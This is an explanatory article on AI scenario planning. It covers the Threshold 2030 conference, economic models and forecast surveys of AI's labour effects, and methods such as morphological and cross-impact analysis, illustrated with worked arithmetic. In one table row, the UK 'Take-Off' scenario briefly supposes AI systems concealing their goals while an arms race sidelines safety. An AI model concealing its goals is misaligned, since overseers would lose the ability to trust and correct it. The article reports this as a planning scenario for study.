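# AI scenario planning that combines worldbuilding, causal economic models and expert forecasts

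## What is a conditional AI scenario, and why combine stories, models and forecasts?

AI scenario planning means assuming a particular future for artificial intelligence and working out what would follow for jobs, incomes, firms and governments. Oil companies and climate scientists were using scenarios decades before anyone applied them to AI. Some recent AI exercises combine three tools that normally belong to different professions. Worldbuilding, which is similar to a novelist's work, describes in narrative detail how people, firms and governments would live and act in the assumed future. A causal economic model is a set of equations that turn assumptions about AI into economic outcomes through stated mechanisms. Forecasters, who may be economists or people with a good record of predicting events, supply numbers based on their judgement.

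Suppose that by 2030 AI systems can do almost all cognitive work, roughly the work that people now do at desks. Suppose nothing else.

A worldbuilder uses that assumption to imagine a society. She might follow an insurance-claims handler through an ordinary week. His firm keeps him on to sign letters written by software, because the regulator wants a human name on them. His sister, an electrician, turns customers away. Their town is arguing over whether the college should still teach accounting. This sketch is invented, but participants at Threshold 2030, an expert conference held in October 2024, wrote many pages of similar sketches.

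An economic modeller produces quantities. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from an institute of the AI company Anthropic, models nearly the same assumption. In its "extreme" scenario, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030. GDP growth then reaches 15% a year, and the labour share, the part of national income that goes to workers, falls from 60% to 45%. Compared with a world without AI, wages end up 11.5% lower in cognitive occupations and 34% higher in all others. Nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed. Unemployment across the whole workforce is nearly 12%, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026).

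Forecasters answer with a probability, a best guess or a range. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026) surveyed economists, staff of AI companies, policy researchers, the general public and superforecasters (people with a verified record of unusually accurate forecasts). The average economist saw a 61.4% chance of "moderate" or "rapid" AI progress by 2030. The survey then asked respondents to assume the rapid scenario, in which AI systems surpass humans at most cognitive and physical tasks. Under that assumption, the economists expected annual GDP growth of 3.5%. They also expected the share of adults working or looking for work to fall from 62% today to 55% by 2050.

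Each answer is limited on its own. The story of the claims handler's week includes the regulator, which few equations would, but it doesn't show whether there are ten thousand such people or ten million, and a good writer could make the opposite story just as convincing. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks* cites a description of scenario methods as "methodological chaos" and adds that readers are often left wondering whether the story was based on any quantitative model.

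The economic model has the opposite problem. Its quantities are consistent with one another because one set of equations produces them all, but it includes only the forces its makers wrote down. Korinek and colleagues acknowledge leaving out catastrophic risks, politics, business cycles and financial disruption. They also leave out rapid advances in robotics, which is largely why they stop at 2030, and they attach no probability to any of their scenarios.

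A forecaster can supply the probability, and can allow for politics and human stubbornness without writing an equation for either. But the number doesn't include the reasoning behind it. This limits its practical use, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) point out in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND report that RAND says was drafted mostly by language models. A minister who hears that an event has a 20% chance learns little about whether a given policy would change that chance.

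### Capability, diffusion and economic effect

Some of the gap between 15% and 3.5% growth may be real disagreement, but the two figures also rest on different premises. The 15% is a growth rate for 2030, and Korinek and colleagues assumed in their model how widely the economy uses AI. Karger and colleagues specified only what AI systems could do. They warned respondents that regulation, social norms or the difficulty of fitting AI into existing work could delay its use, and left them to judge the delay.

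Arguments about AI's economic future involve three linked stages and can go wrong by confusing them. Capability is what AI systems can do. Diffusion is the spread of a technology from being available to being used. Economic effect is what that use does to output, wages and employment. Contract review, an example used by Korinek and colleagues, involves all three. An AI system may be able to review any contract, but law firms may still use it for only some of theirs. Whether junior lawyers then lose work depends on how many more contracts clients want checked once the price falls.

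Sarma and colleagues similarly distinguish between when a capability first exists, when it is deployed in widely used products, and when society starts to change measurably. Computer scientists mostly forecast when the capability will exist, and economists mostly forecast when society will change. One expert can therefore predict artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most economically valuable work) by 2030 while another predicts no major effect on labour until 2045, and both can be right.

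The gaps can vary in length. Sarma and colleagues note that productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after factories first adopted electricity. They contrast this with ChatGPT, which reached 100 million users within two months. The comparison is somewhat uneven, since signing up for a website is a smaller step than rebuilding a factory around electric motors, but it does show that distribution, at least, need not delay AI for long.

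The wording of a capability assumption can also change which obstacles count as part of capability and which count as part of adoption. In the survey by Karger and colleagues, an AI system had "achieved" a capability only if it worked as cheaply and as reliably as humans do today. That condition rules out high cost as a reason for slow adoption, but law, habit and the work of reorganising a firm could still cause delays.

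### Conditional and unconditional forecasts

A scenario describes one possible future, with or without a probability. Planners have long disagreed about whether to attach one. A capability scenario specifies only what AI systems can do by a given date and leaves the consequences open. It becomes a conditional AI scenario when someone uses it as the premise of a question, such as "If AI can do this by 2030, what happens to wages?"

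The answer to such a question is a conditional forecast, one that assumes a stated event or scenario occurs. Making one doesn't commit the forecaster to a view on how likely the scenario is. An unconditional forecast weighs all possible futures by their probability. Karger and colleagues call it "all-things-considered", which is a better name because "unconditional" can suggest that the forecaster ignored AI. Their median respondent's unconditional forecast was growth of 2.5% a year, somewhat above the 2.0% typical of medium-run forecasts from government agencies and private forecasters. That figure includes the effects respondents expected from AI, discounted for their doubts about it.

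One piece of arithmetic connects the two kinds of forecast. Take a museum. In a normal year it expects 100,000 visitors, and any figure from 80,000 to 120,000 is equally likely. There is a 10% chance that it will secure the loan of a famous painting, and in that case it expects 500,000. The mean forecast for next year is the average of the means under each scenario, weighted by the scenarios' probabilities:

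(0.9 × 100,000) + (0.1 × 500,000) = 140,000

The museum is very unlikely to get about 140,000 visitors next year. Without the painting it gets 120,000 at most, and with it far more. The mean is still the right figure for some purposes, such as expected ticket income, because it weights the unlikely scenario by its probability.

The true number is equally likely to be above or below the median. Normal years carry 90 of the 100 points of probability, spread evenly between 80,000 and 120,000. Counting up from the bottom, the fiftieth point falls at about 102,000, which is the median. If the painting would bring five million people, the mean would jump to 590,000. The median would stay at about 102,000 because it depends on how probable the painting is, not on the size of the crowd, so a manager who looked only at the median would hire no extra guards.

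The averaging rule can also test whether forecasts are consistent. Suppose a curator gives the painting a 10% chance of coming, and her mean forecast is 110,000 visitors overall and 100,000 without the painting. The case without the painting contributes 90,000 to the overall mean (90% of 100,000), so the case with it must contribute the other 20,000. Since that case has a 10% probability, its mean must be 200,000. If she also expects 500,000 visitors with the painting, her forecasts are incoherent, meaning they cannot all hold under the rules of probability.

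Applying the test to AI calls for two cautions. First, the scenarios must not overlap, and together they must cover everything that could happen. Karger and colleagues dealt with this by asking people to choose whichever of the slow, moderate and rapid scenarios came closest on balance, even if AI progressed quickly in some fields and slowly in others. Second, a weighted average of conditional medians need not equal the overall median. In the museum example, an overall median of 102,000 is compatible with 500,000 if the painting comes. Likewise, the 2.5% growth forecast is the median respondent's, so it can't be reconstructed by weighting the conditional figures. It would be the same whether the most optimistic respondents expected growth of 5% or 50%.

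### Where the method came from

Scenario planning began with stories. The management magazine strategy+business traces it to the late 1940s, when Herman Kahn, a defence analyst at RAND, began telling brief stories about how hostile nations might use nuclear weapons. At the oil company Shell, Pierre Wack and his colleague Newland turned the method into a business practice and led the scenario team through the oil crises of the 1970s. According to Harvard Business Review (2013), the team had to some extent foreseen those crises, but Shell's kind of scenario planning was never really about prediction.

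Wack (1985), in *Scenarios*, recalled that forecasts had served companies reasonably well in the stable 1950s and 1960s, but that from the early 1970s their errors became more frequent and occasionally enormous. *Three Decades of Scenario Planning in Shell* (2005) explains that forecasters usually assume tomorrow will look much like today, so their forecasts work well until the world changes in a major way, which is when a company most needs them.

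Quantitative studies of the global future developed mostly separately from all this. The Millennium Ecosystem Assessment, an international study of the world's ecosystems, divides work on global scenarios into numerical simulation and narrative, which overlap little. The "story and simulation" method, which PBL, the Dutch environmental assessment agency, credits to Alcamo in 2001, was an attempt to combine them. A group of experts and stakeholders writes the storylines. Modellers translate each storyline into inputs, such as population growth or energy prices, and run their models. If the results do not support a story, the writers may revise it.

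Kok (2009) saw stories and models as a good match because stories involve the people concerned and stimulate creative thinking, while models add numbers and rigour. The weak point is translating the stories into model inputs. Ross and Ross (2026) observe in *AI-Simulated Expert Panels for Socio-Technical Scenarios and Decision Guidance* that this step still relies heavily on the modeller's interpretation, and that the resulting inputs may be only loosely connected to the narrative. For example, if governments cooperate little in a storyline, one modeller may enter a tariff of 5% and another 25% without either misreading it.

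Climate research has gone furthest in pairing stories with numbers, in the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways, five narratives of how societies might develop up to 2100. According to *European Energy Vision 2060* (2025), the pathways combine storylines that explain how the elements of each future fit together with data on population, urbanisation and GDP per head. Several research institutes then combine each narrative with a target for greenhouse gases and run the narratives through integrated assessment models, which link the economy and energy use to the climate. *Quantifying Decarbonization Speed Across Climate Scenarios* (2026) treats the results as an ensemble of alternative pathways, each internally consistent. Climate researchers already had trajectories for greenhouse gases. According to *Uncertainty Quantification in Portfolio Temperature Alignment* (2024), the narratives added an economic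 and social rationale for these trajectories by describing the kind of world that would produce those emissions.

People who plan for AI took up these methods for much the same reason as Shell. In NBER's *The Economics of Transformative AI*, Korinek says he turned to scenario planning because AI's path and timing are profoundly uncertain. He and Donghyun Suh compared business as usual with two futures in which transformative AI arrives in five years or in twenty. Transformative AI here means AI that changes the economy and society on the scale of the industrial revolution. The think tank Centre for Future Generations (CFG) names both Shell's energy scenarios and the climate pathways among its models. It learned from the pathways that an AI future needs a setting, with its own levels of inequality and government competence. The British Government Office for Science also uses scenarios, and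 its *AI Scenarios 2030* (2026) follows an earlier set it developed in 2023. A January 2024 commentary presented by the Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) in turn called on climate researchers to build AI into their pathways.

The climate pathways draw on long statistical records of population and national income, and several institutes run the same five narratives through established models. Nothing comparable exists for advanced AI. Korinek and colleagues note that published estimates of its effect on productivity span orders of magnitude and are hard to compare because many rest on different analytical frameworks. CFG adds that the speed of change in AI limits the use of historical analogies.

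This shortage of data is much of the reason for adding expert forecasts, which story and simulation did not include. AI planners often have only somebody's judgement where climate modellers can use a data series. Stating that judgement as a number attached to an explicit assumption is better than leaving it implicit in a story's plot or a model's settings. Sarma and colleagues recommend asking forecasters conditional questions, such as how AI's trajectory would change under a different investment or diplomatic strategy, and using scenario planning to find the conditions worth asking about. They also concede that the field lacks the resolved forecasts needed to check its forecasters' calibration, which is how closely the probabilities they state match how often the events happen.

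## How did Threshold 2030 combine the three methods?

At the Threshold 2030 conference in Boston on 30 and 31 October 2024, about thirty people worked through worldbuilding, causal modelling and forecasting. Convergence Analysis, a research group that studies AI scenarios, ran the conference with the forecasting website Metaculus. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, supported it financially. The participants were economists, AI policy experts and professional forecasters. Some came from AI companies, including OpenAI and DeepMind, and others from the UN, the OECD, MIT and Stanford.

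*Conference Report* (Cheng, Bullock and colleagues, 2025) summarises a much longer document that contains 80 pages of analysis and more than 100 pages of attendees' writing. The summary gives the attendance as 30, but Convergence's *convergence 2024 impact review* gives it as 25. The larger figure may include people from the organisers and the funder, which both appear on the list of participating organisations.

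### The scenarios and the programme

The organisers opened with three capability scenarios for 2030. In Scenario 1, AI systems are stronger versions of the language models of 2024, with much the same limits. They mostly respond to instructions and don't act on their own initiative. In Scenario 2, they beat people at 95% of tasks with clear boundaries, but they are worse at combining tasks, juggling responsibilities and dealing with other people, so they still need supervision. In Scenario 3, they match or surpass people in every kind of cognitive work and can serve as "drop-in" replacements in nearly all jobs.

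Scenario 3 can be read in two ways because it refers to both cognitive work and "nearly all jobs", and some jobs, such as roofing, are mostly physical. An attendee who took "nearly all jobs" literally would imagine far more unemployment than one who thought only of office work. The published description also doesn't mention cost, whereas Karger and colleagues later told their respondents to assume that AI worked as cheaply as people do.

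On the first day, the attendees wrote about life in each scenario and, in their own time, answered ten forecasting questions on Metaculus. On the second day, they split into five groups, drew causal diagrams, and then debated what would happen to the labour share. On both days, they drafted forecasting questions for others to use.

Threshold 2030 used the three methods separately for most of the conference. The attendees answered the ten questions before drawing any diagrams, and Cheng and colleagues explain that they based their answers on their existing beliefs about AI, not on the scenarios. The methods were combined only on the second day, when the groups used their diagrams to predict measurable quantities in 2030, assuming Scenario 3 had come true. Those predictions had a stated premise, a mechanism and a number. The summary lists none of them, and the figures it gives come from the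 first day's questions.

### What the attendees wrote

The worldbuilders each worked alone, and the organisers then picked out eight themes from what they wrote. The first was unemployment, which rose modestly in Scenario 1, while wages fell in creative industries. In Scenario 3, at the other end of the range, unemployment reached 40% and governments introduced a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone whether or not they work. Cheng and colleagues don't report which country the 40% figure was for or how many attendees gave it, so it could come from a single writer.

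The writers expected job losses to vary by occupation. Transport and technology workers would lose their jobs early, while skilled manual workers and people in prestigious professions would mostly use AI as an aid. Owners of capital would receive a growing share of national income, but some workers in skilled and service occupations would earn more than before.

Prices would fall, first for digital services. The attendees noted that cheaper services add little to growth if people don't want much more of them. Suppose, for example, that the price of tax advice halves and people buy 10% more of it. Total spending on tax advice then falls by 45%. Customers have money left over, but whether the economy grows depends on what they do with it and on whether the former tax advisers find other work.

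The remaining themes had less to do with economics. Some attendees imagined that in Scenario 3, AI systems would draft most of the political agenda while people kept the final say on critical decisions. Others considered whether an AI agent might gain a limited legal personality, as a company has, so that it could do legal or financial work. They thought AI was unlikely to gain human-like rights by 2030. They also wrote about people who had lost the jobs they built their identity around, and about voters who demanded redistribution or turned to local labour.

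The attendees expected weak infrastructure and slow-moving institutions to limit the use of AI even in the advanced scenarios, which is hard to reconcile with the 40% unemployment figure. Scenario 3 describes what AI can do in 2030, so 40% unemployment that same year requires employers to replace people almost as soon as AI can do their work. The two ideas could come from different writers, or from one writer thinking of different countries. The summary condenses a hundred pages by thirty people, so it may not describe a world that any one of them believed in.

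### Five causal diagrams

A causal diagram shows variables joined by arrows, and each arrow means that one variable affects another. The conference diagrams included outcomes, such as total factor productivity (TFP, the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital combined). They also included observables, which people can measure, and intermediate variables linking observables to outcomes.

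Cheng and colleagues give an example of each type: the median duration of a clinical trial in 2030, the regulation of AI in drug testing, and TFP. These could be connected if the regulator allowed drug companies to replace part of a human trial with an AI system's predictions, which would shorten trials. A company could then bring more drugs to market each year with the same scientists and laboratories. This would be a rise in TFP, because the company would produce more from the same inputs.

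Trial duration is a useful proxy for a regulator's strictness because it can be measured in months, while strictness has no natural unit. But trials could also become shorter because software finds suitable patients faster, even if the rules stay the same. A forecaster could then wrongly conclude that regulators had relaxed.

The arrows also don't show size or timing, so someone can agree with every arrow in the diagram and still expect no effect on TFP by 2030. In an example with invented numbers, drug-making is 1% of the economy and becomes 30% more productive, which raises TFP across the whole economy by only about 0.3%. If reform also cuts a trial that starts in 2027 from eight years to five, the drug arrives in 2032, two years after the date in the scenario.

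The group working on TFP named five influences on it: workers' skills, the quality of the AI systems, the accumulation of knowledge, competition between firms, and how easily labour and capital move to where they are most productive. The group pointed out that AI labour can move almost without limit. For example, a firm could in principle add a thousand AI analysts for an afternoon.

A second group diagrammed the causes of diffusion, which it defined as the share of cognitive work that AI automates by 2030. It traced that share to access, regulation, implementation and cost. Access depends partly on geopolitics and on how far freely available AI models lag behind closed ones. Implementation depends on whether people trust the systems and whether the information needed for a job exists in digital form. The first group had named slow diffusion as a barrier to productivity gains in its TFP diagram.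 A full economic model would have to join the two diagrams so that a delay in adoption lowered the productivity figure.

The third group chose the Palma ratio, which divides the income share of the richest 10% by that of the poorest 40%. If the richest 10% receive 30% of all income and the poorest 40% receive 20%, the ratio is 1.5. If those shares change to 36% and 18%, it rises to 2. The group attributed changes in the ratio to conditions for workers, conditions for owners of capital, and how easily AI can substitute for labour. They then used transport as an example for a smaller model of the gap between income from capital and income from work. In their example, self-driving cars replace drivers, a few companies come to own the ride-hailing fleets, and some new jobs appear in robot maintenance.

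The Palma ratio is an odd way to measure the effects of a technology that does office work, because it compares the richest 10% with the poorest 40% and leaves out the half of the population in between. If income moves from middle-ranking office workers to shareholders, the ratio reflects the shareholders' gain but not the office workers' loss, unless those workers fall into the poorest 40%.

The group working on the GDP of developing countries argued that these countries supply energy and raw materials for AI as well as receiving it from abroad. They could gain from higher productivity and from tourism by remote workers, but rich countries might stop buying services from them that AI could perform at home. In India, the group's test case, the outsourcing industry could suffer, but the country has a large pool of technical talent, and AI might improve its public services. Patchy internet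 access and the divide between cities and countryside would slow adoption.

The fifth group used the OECD's Better Life Index, a set of well-being measures, and looked at safety, physical and mental health, economic security and the environment. Its diagram had arrows for both harmful and helpful effects on mental health. Losing a job can take away a person's sense of purpose, while a stronger safety net or shorter working hours can help. The diagram doesn't show how large these effects are, so it can't be used to tell whether people end up better or worse off.

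### The forecasts

Metaculus' *Threshold 2030 Econ Forecasting* (2024) is a series of ten questions that opened on 30 October 2024, with an end date of 31 December 2029. One question asked whether AI would outperform superforecasters before 2030. Another asked how many of the ten most important AI advances between 2025 and 2030 an AI system would discover.

The attendees' economic forecasts for 2030 were modest. They expected 6% more physicians, 9% fewer programmers and a stable labour share of world GDP. They also expected global median income to rise by $2.56, which Cheng and colleagues consider roughly in line with current trends. That figure is probably per day, because the attendees' list of the most important questions uses daily median income.

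They also report "a moderate (2%) increase in global unemployment", which is ambiguous. If the rate started at 5%, an increase of two percentage points would raise it to 7%, while a 2% increase in the rate itself would raise it to 5.1%. The first reading seems more likely, because Cheng and colleagues call the 6% rise in physicians "slight", and it would be strange to call a smaller proportional change "moderate". The calculations below therefore assume percentage points.

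Metaculus has since published forecasts for some of the same occupations. Its *Labor Automation Forecasting Hub* gives a central forecast of 3.6% more physicians in the United States in 2030 than in 2025, with a range from 2.4% fewer to 9.1% more. That is lower than the 6% forecast from Boston, but the newer forecast starts from a later year and covers only one country, so we can't infer much from the difference about whether forecasters have changed their minds.

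The labour share got the longest discussion. One side argued that it would rise, or at least hold up, because AI would spread slowly and make workers more productive in the meantime. Some added that the "true" labour share could rise as goods became cheaper. This last argument is weak because cheaper goods increase what both wages and dividends can buy. Workers' share of the total improves only if the things they buy become cheaper faster than the things shareholders buy.

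The other side argued that AI was moving from helping workers to replacing them, and gave call centres, content creation and transport as examples. They also pointed out that the labour share can fall without pay cuts. If workers earn 60 of a national income of 100, and national income grows to 120 while their pay stays the same, their share drops from 60% to 50%.

Opinion settled on a roughly stable labour share in 2030, with much more doubt about later years. The sceptics' main evidence was that, in their view, the labour share had stayed flat through earlier technological changes, including the arrival of the internet. This is reasonable evidence about Scenario 1 but much weaker evidence about Scenario 3, because employers could never use the internet as a drop-in replacement for nearly all of their staff.

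### Do the stories contradict the numbers?

The organisers were struck that attendees described transformed societies in writing but forecast nearly normal figures. They took this as a sign that practical obstacles would hold AI back even if its capabilities advanced quickly. Attendees did say this in their writing and in the debate. But the forecasts alone can't support the conclusion, because attendees who doubted Scenario 3 would have given the same modest figures.

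An attendee can write a sincere story about mass unemployment in the morning and forecast 7% unemployment in the afternoon without contradicting herself, as the averaging rule from the museum example shows. Suppose she expects global unemployment in 2030 to be 40% if Scenario 3 happens and 5% if it doesn't, a difference of 35 points. If her mean forecast is 7%, two points above 5%, she must give Scenario 3 a probability of 2 ÷ 35, or about 6%.

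The answer changes a good deal if she thinks 40% is too high as an average for Scenario 3:

| Mean unemployment if Scenario 3 happens | Probability of Scenario 3 implied by a mean forecast of 7% |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6% |
| 25% | 10% |
| 15% | 20% |
| 10% | 40% |

The first row describes someone who doubts that AI will become that capable by 2030. The last row describes someone who thinks it quite likely but expects little effect on employment by then. Both submit the same forecast, but a government might want to act very differently depending on which of them is right.

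The Metaculus question was about the whole world, but a scenario with 40% unemployment may well describe only one rich country. If unemployment reached 40% in countries with a quarter of the world's workers and stayed at 5% elsewhere, the global rate would be just under 14%. A mean forecast of 7% would then imply about a 23% probability of Scenario 3.

Cheng and colleagues don't specify whether the published figures are means or medians. If they are medians, someone could give Scenario 3 a 30% chance and still answer only a little above 5%, just as the possible loan barely moved the museum's median.

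The forecast for programmers allows a rough cross-check. According to the summary, Scenario 3 could lead to a near-complete displacement of human labour in cognitive fields. If that means 90% fewer programmers, and their number stays the same in the other scenarios, a mean decline of 9% implies a 10% chance of Scenario 3. That matches the second row of the table. The forecast of a stable labour share is also consistent with a 10% chance. In the extreme scenario of Korinek and colleagues, the labour share falls by 15 points, and a 10% chance of such a fall lowers the mean by only 1.5 points. All three forecasts are therefore compatible with the belief that Scenario 3 has a 10% chance and would bring 25% unemployment. However, the 90% and the 25% are guesses, so we don't know whether any attendee believed this.

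An attendee's story and forecast could also be truly inconsistent. If she gave Scenario 3 a 30% chance and expected it to bring 40% unemployment worldwide, her mean forecast should have been more than ten points above normal. If it was only two points above, either her story overstated what she believed or her forecast was too low. Vivid detail can make an unlikely event feel probable, so the first explanation is worth taking seriously.

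The organisers could have checked each attendee's forecasts for consistency by asking two questions: "How likely is each of the three scenarios?" and "What will global unemployment be in 2030 if Scenario 3 happens?", repeating the second for the other scenarios. The summary doesn't include answers to either question. The second is more informative because it separates doubt about what AI will be able to do from doubt about how quickly employers will use it.

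Later surveys have asked this kind of question. Karger and colleagues asked respondents how likely their rapid scenario was and what they would forecast if it occurred. Economists gave it a 14% probability. If the Boston attendees had given Scenario 3 the same probability and had expected 40% unemployment under it, their mean forecast should have risen by about five points instead of two. This comparison is rough because the survey took place more than a year later and its rapid scenario covers physical as well as cognitive tasks.

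The attendees wrote more than eighty new forecasting questions, on subjects from energy prices to drones, and chose the five they thought most critical. These concern the share of workers that AI will eventually replace, world unemployment, the labour share, median income, and whether AI will outperform professional forecasters. None of the five, as worded in the summary, is conditional on a level of AI capability. An unemployment rate of 5% in 2030, for example, would not by itself show whether AI fell short of expectations or advanced rapidly while the labour market adjusted.

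### Later gatherings

In 2026 the Windfall Trust, an independent organisation that works on sharing the wealth AI might create, gathered about 40 experts in technology, economics and public policy in Washington to consider American society in 2030. The Wall Street Journal reported on the meeting, and Xataka's *40 expertos se encerraron para resolver un problema* retells the report in Spanish. The experts worked with one scenario, "Prosperity on paper", in which productivity and share prices are soaring but underemployment has risen from 8% to 14%, meaning that more people have casual or part-time work, or jobs for which they are overqualified.

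Unlike Boston's themes, the scenario covers what happens when office workers who lose their jobs retrain as plumbers, electricians and bricklayers. Wages in those trades rise at first, then fall back as the newcomers arrive, so learning a trade works best for people who do it early.

Xataka describes the 14% as something the experts foresee, but also presents it as part of the scenario under discussion. If it was part of the scenario, it was a premise and doesn't show what the experts thought likely. A reader could easily compare it with the two-point rise from Boston and conclude that experts had become much more pessimistic in under two years. The two numbers also measure different things, because most underemployed people have jobs.

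According to Xataka, AI has nearly doubled American GDP in the scenario. Doubling GDP between 2026 and 2030 would take growth of about 19% a year, faster than the 15% that Korinek and colleagues reach in their extreme scenario. Xataka may have confused this with a near-doubling of the growth rate, which would be a far milder assumption.

The Washington meeting, unlike the Boston one, was meant to produce concrete economic policies for AI, an area where Cheng and colleagues had concluded that research was badly lacking. The Windfall Trust's guests proposed retraining, a universal basic income, taxes on AI companies and a public fund to hold part of the profits. They also admitted that political polarisation would make reforms on this scale hard to pass. Whether the scenario has a 5% or a 50% chance may not matter much for discussing remedies, but it does for deciding how much to spend on them.

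The research organisation RAND has also given groups a crisis to respond to, but has repeated the exercise many times. *Infinite Potential* (Sytsma, 2026) draws together observations from 26 games in which players respond to severe economic disruption caused by advanced AI. They work out what governments would need to cope, and what to prepare beforehand. If group after group finds that it lacks the same power or the same information, the gap probably isn't due to who took part, as it might be in a single meeting. It could still be a product of the games' design, since all 26 drew on just two scenarios.

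## How are AI scenarios constructed?

Some scenario builders list the main uncertainties about AI and combine them systematically. Some score how strongly each part of a future would influence the others, to find consistent combinations. Others write a single year-by-year account of the future, or start from a future they want and work out what would lead to it.

### Combining uncertainties

Morphological analysis starts with a list of uncertainties, such as how fast AI improves and how widely firms adopt it. The analyst gives each one a few possible values and treats every combination as a candidate future. Six uncertainties with three values each give

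3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 729

combinations. At ten minutes each, reading through them would take about three working weeks, and a minister might have time for five. Most of the work therefore lies in cutting the list.

Analysts save time by checking pairs of values instead of whole futures. Six uncertainties with three possible values each produce 729 futures but only 135 pairs of values to check, because there are 15 pairs of uncertainties with nine combinations each. Rejecting the combination of rapid AI progress and low adoption removes 81 futures, a ninth of the total, since the other four uncertainties can still take three values each. A mistaken rejection is serious and easy to overlook, because nobody writes scenarios for the futures it removes.

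The Government Office for Science used a simpler grid for its first AI scenarios in 2023. It combined two extreme outcomes for each of five uncertainties (capability, access, safety, adoption and geopolitics), giving 32 combinations. Staff tested each outcome against the others and discarded the combinations that made no sense, which left 13. Experts then voted for the five they found most diverse and informative, so a likely scenario could have been excluded because it was less informative.

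For the 2026 set, the office kept the method but made labour displacement a sixth uncertainty. It had previously been part of adoption, which mixed up how widely people use AI with what AI does to their jobs. Each uncertainty now has a scale from 1 to 5, so there are 15,625 possible combinations of scores. The office again settled on five scenarios, which share three levels of capability:

| Scenario | What AI can do by 2030 | What else happens |
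|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | Outperforms people at a minority of cognitive tasks | Firms give AI little autonomy, and job losses stay within certain roles and sectors |
| Open Frontier | The same | Freely available models come close to the best closed ones, and misuse spreads |
| Augmented Growth | Matches most people at most cognitive tasks | People stay involved in most tasks, and the economy booms |
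| Transformation Economy | The same | Many cognitive workers lose their jobs, and most profits go abroad |
| Take-Off | Outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | An arms race pushes safety aside, and AI systems conceal their goals |

The grid helps planners distinguish scenarios such as Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, in which AI is about equally capable but workers do far better in one than in the other. A planner who varied only capability would have had to choose one of these outcomes and might not have realized they were making a choice.

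The office acknowledges its own assumption that more capable AI will generally be more widely adopted. None of the five scenarios combines rapid progress with low adoption, although the office accepts that law, culture or restricted access could produce that combination. The omission matters because many economists may have such a future in mind. The economists surveyed by Karger and colleagues expected modest growth even under rapid AI progress, and slow adoption is one obvious reason for this.

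The scenarios are also awkward to use as conditions for forecasts. Asking what happens to office jobs in Transformation Economy would be pointless because the scenario already includes the answer. Forecasters couldn't combine their forecasts for the five scenarios into an overall average, as in the museum example, because the scenarios overlap and the real future may move from one to another. The office designed the scenarios for testing policies. It left out any new British government policy so that officials can add one and see how it would fare in each future, and it chose not to estimate how likely each future is.

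The Centre for Future Generations followed the same steps with more uncertainties. It began with 25 and kept the nine it judged most independent of one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question, such as whether AI agents can make AI research at least three times faster. Nine questions have 512 possible sets of answers. The team eliminated many of these by examining the answers two or three at a time, and published some of its reasons.

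Scenario builders exclude some futures because of an assumption about how the world works. CFG dropped futures in which the United States and China race for AI supremacy before AI can speed up its own development, on the grounds that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without that feedback. This is debatable, since the United States and the Soviet Union raced to the moon in the 1960s even though rockets couldn't speed up their own development.

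CFG also left out futures in which powerful AI models are free to download and nobody misuses them on a large scale, "not because it is unlikely" but because misuse gives policymakers more to prepare for. That choice is sensible for a planning exercise, but it raises the share of scenarios that end badly, so that share is not a reliable measure of risk.

Another of CFG's rules seems to exclude more futures than intended. Unless there is an international agreement, CFG treats a clear front-runner and a narrow American lead over China as incompatible. A front-runner is a developer at least a year ahead of its competitors, and a narrow lead means that the best American developer is less than a year ahead of the best Chinese one. These conditions contradict each other if the front-runner is American, but at least on a literal reading, both can hold if it is Chinese, because an American developer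 that is behind is also less than a year ahead. The rule therefore also excludes futures in which China has a clear lead.

Outsiders can find such problems only because CFG recorded what it cut, and keeping such a record is the best argument for morphological analysis. If a novelist never thinks of China leading in AI, nothing in the novel shows that the possibility was left out.

For *Advanced AI Possible Futures* (2025), the Centre for Future Generations (CFG) grouped the remaining combinations into ten draft narratives and showed them to 20 outside experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding people with direct industry ties. The experts' feedback changed some of the stories. CFG had assumed that an arms race would end in open conflict, but some feedback pointed to a long standoff instead, so the finished scenario has both endings. The published set has five core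 scenarios with two endings each. They differ mainly in whether AI progress speeds up or levels off, and in whether one developer dominates or several compete.

CFG considered job loss and rapid adoption as uncertainties but dropped both because they depend largely on other factors, especially what AI can do. That was reasonable for a study of security and governance, but it removes the most interesting question for an economist, because capability, adoption and economic effect can no longer vary separately.

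CFG wrote the stories for its scenarios before adding numbers. For example, the team assumed that the computing power used for the largest AI training run initially grows 2.5-fold a year in the scenario where progress levels off and 3.5-fold a year in the one where it takes off. CFG calls these figures quantitative descriptions of the narratives. They make the scenarios easier to compare, but they can't reveal mistakes in a story, unlike the model runs in story and simulation, which sometimes do.

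### Checking whether the parts fit

A future can pass every pairwise check and still fall apart, because several mild pressures may add up to a strong one. Cross-impact balance analysis, which Weimer-Jehle introduced in 2006, deals with this by adding the pressures together. Experts score how far each state of one factor helps or hinders each state of another, from −3 (strongly hinders) to +3 (strongly helps). For any combination, the analyst then calculates

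support for a state = the sum of the scores it receives from the current states of all the other factors

A combination is consistent if every factor is in the state with the most support. Ties count as consistent.

Suppose there are three factors with two states each: AI progress (fast or slow), regulation (strict or loose) and adoption (high or low). The scores below are invented, based on the assumptions that fast progress and high adoption alarm legislators, strict rules slow things down a little, and high adoption funds more research. Opposite states receive opposite scores, so if fast progress gives strict regulation +2, it gives loose regulation −2.

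| Current state | Score for fast progress | Score for strict regulation | Score for high adoption |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast progress | – | +2 | +2 |
| Slow progress | – | −2 | −2 |
| Strict regulation | −1 | – | −1 |
| Loose regulation | +1 | – | +1 |
| High adoption | +2 | +1 | – |
| Low adoption | −2 | −1 | – |

Many technology investors might hope for a future with fast progress, loose regulation and high adoption. In this combination, fast progress receives +1 from loose regulation and +2 from high adoption, a total of +3. High adoption also gets +3. But strict regulation receives +2 from fast progress and +1 from high adoption, a total of +3, while loose regulation gets −3. The combination is inconsistent because, according to these scores, regulation would not stay loose if progress were that fast and adoption that high.

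The analyst can repair it by switching regulation to strict. This lowers support for both fast progress (−1 from strict regulation, +2 from high adoption) and high adoption to +1. Both remain positive, so all three factors are in their best-supported states. Of the eight possible combinations, only this one and its opposite (slow progress, loose regulation, low adoption) are consistent.

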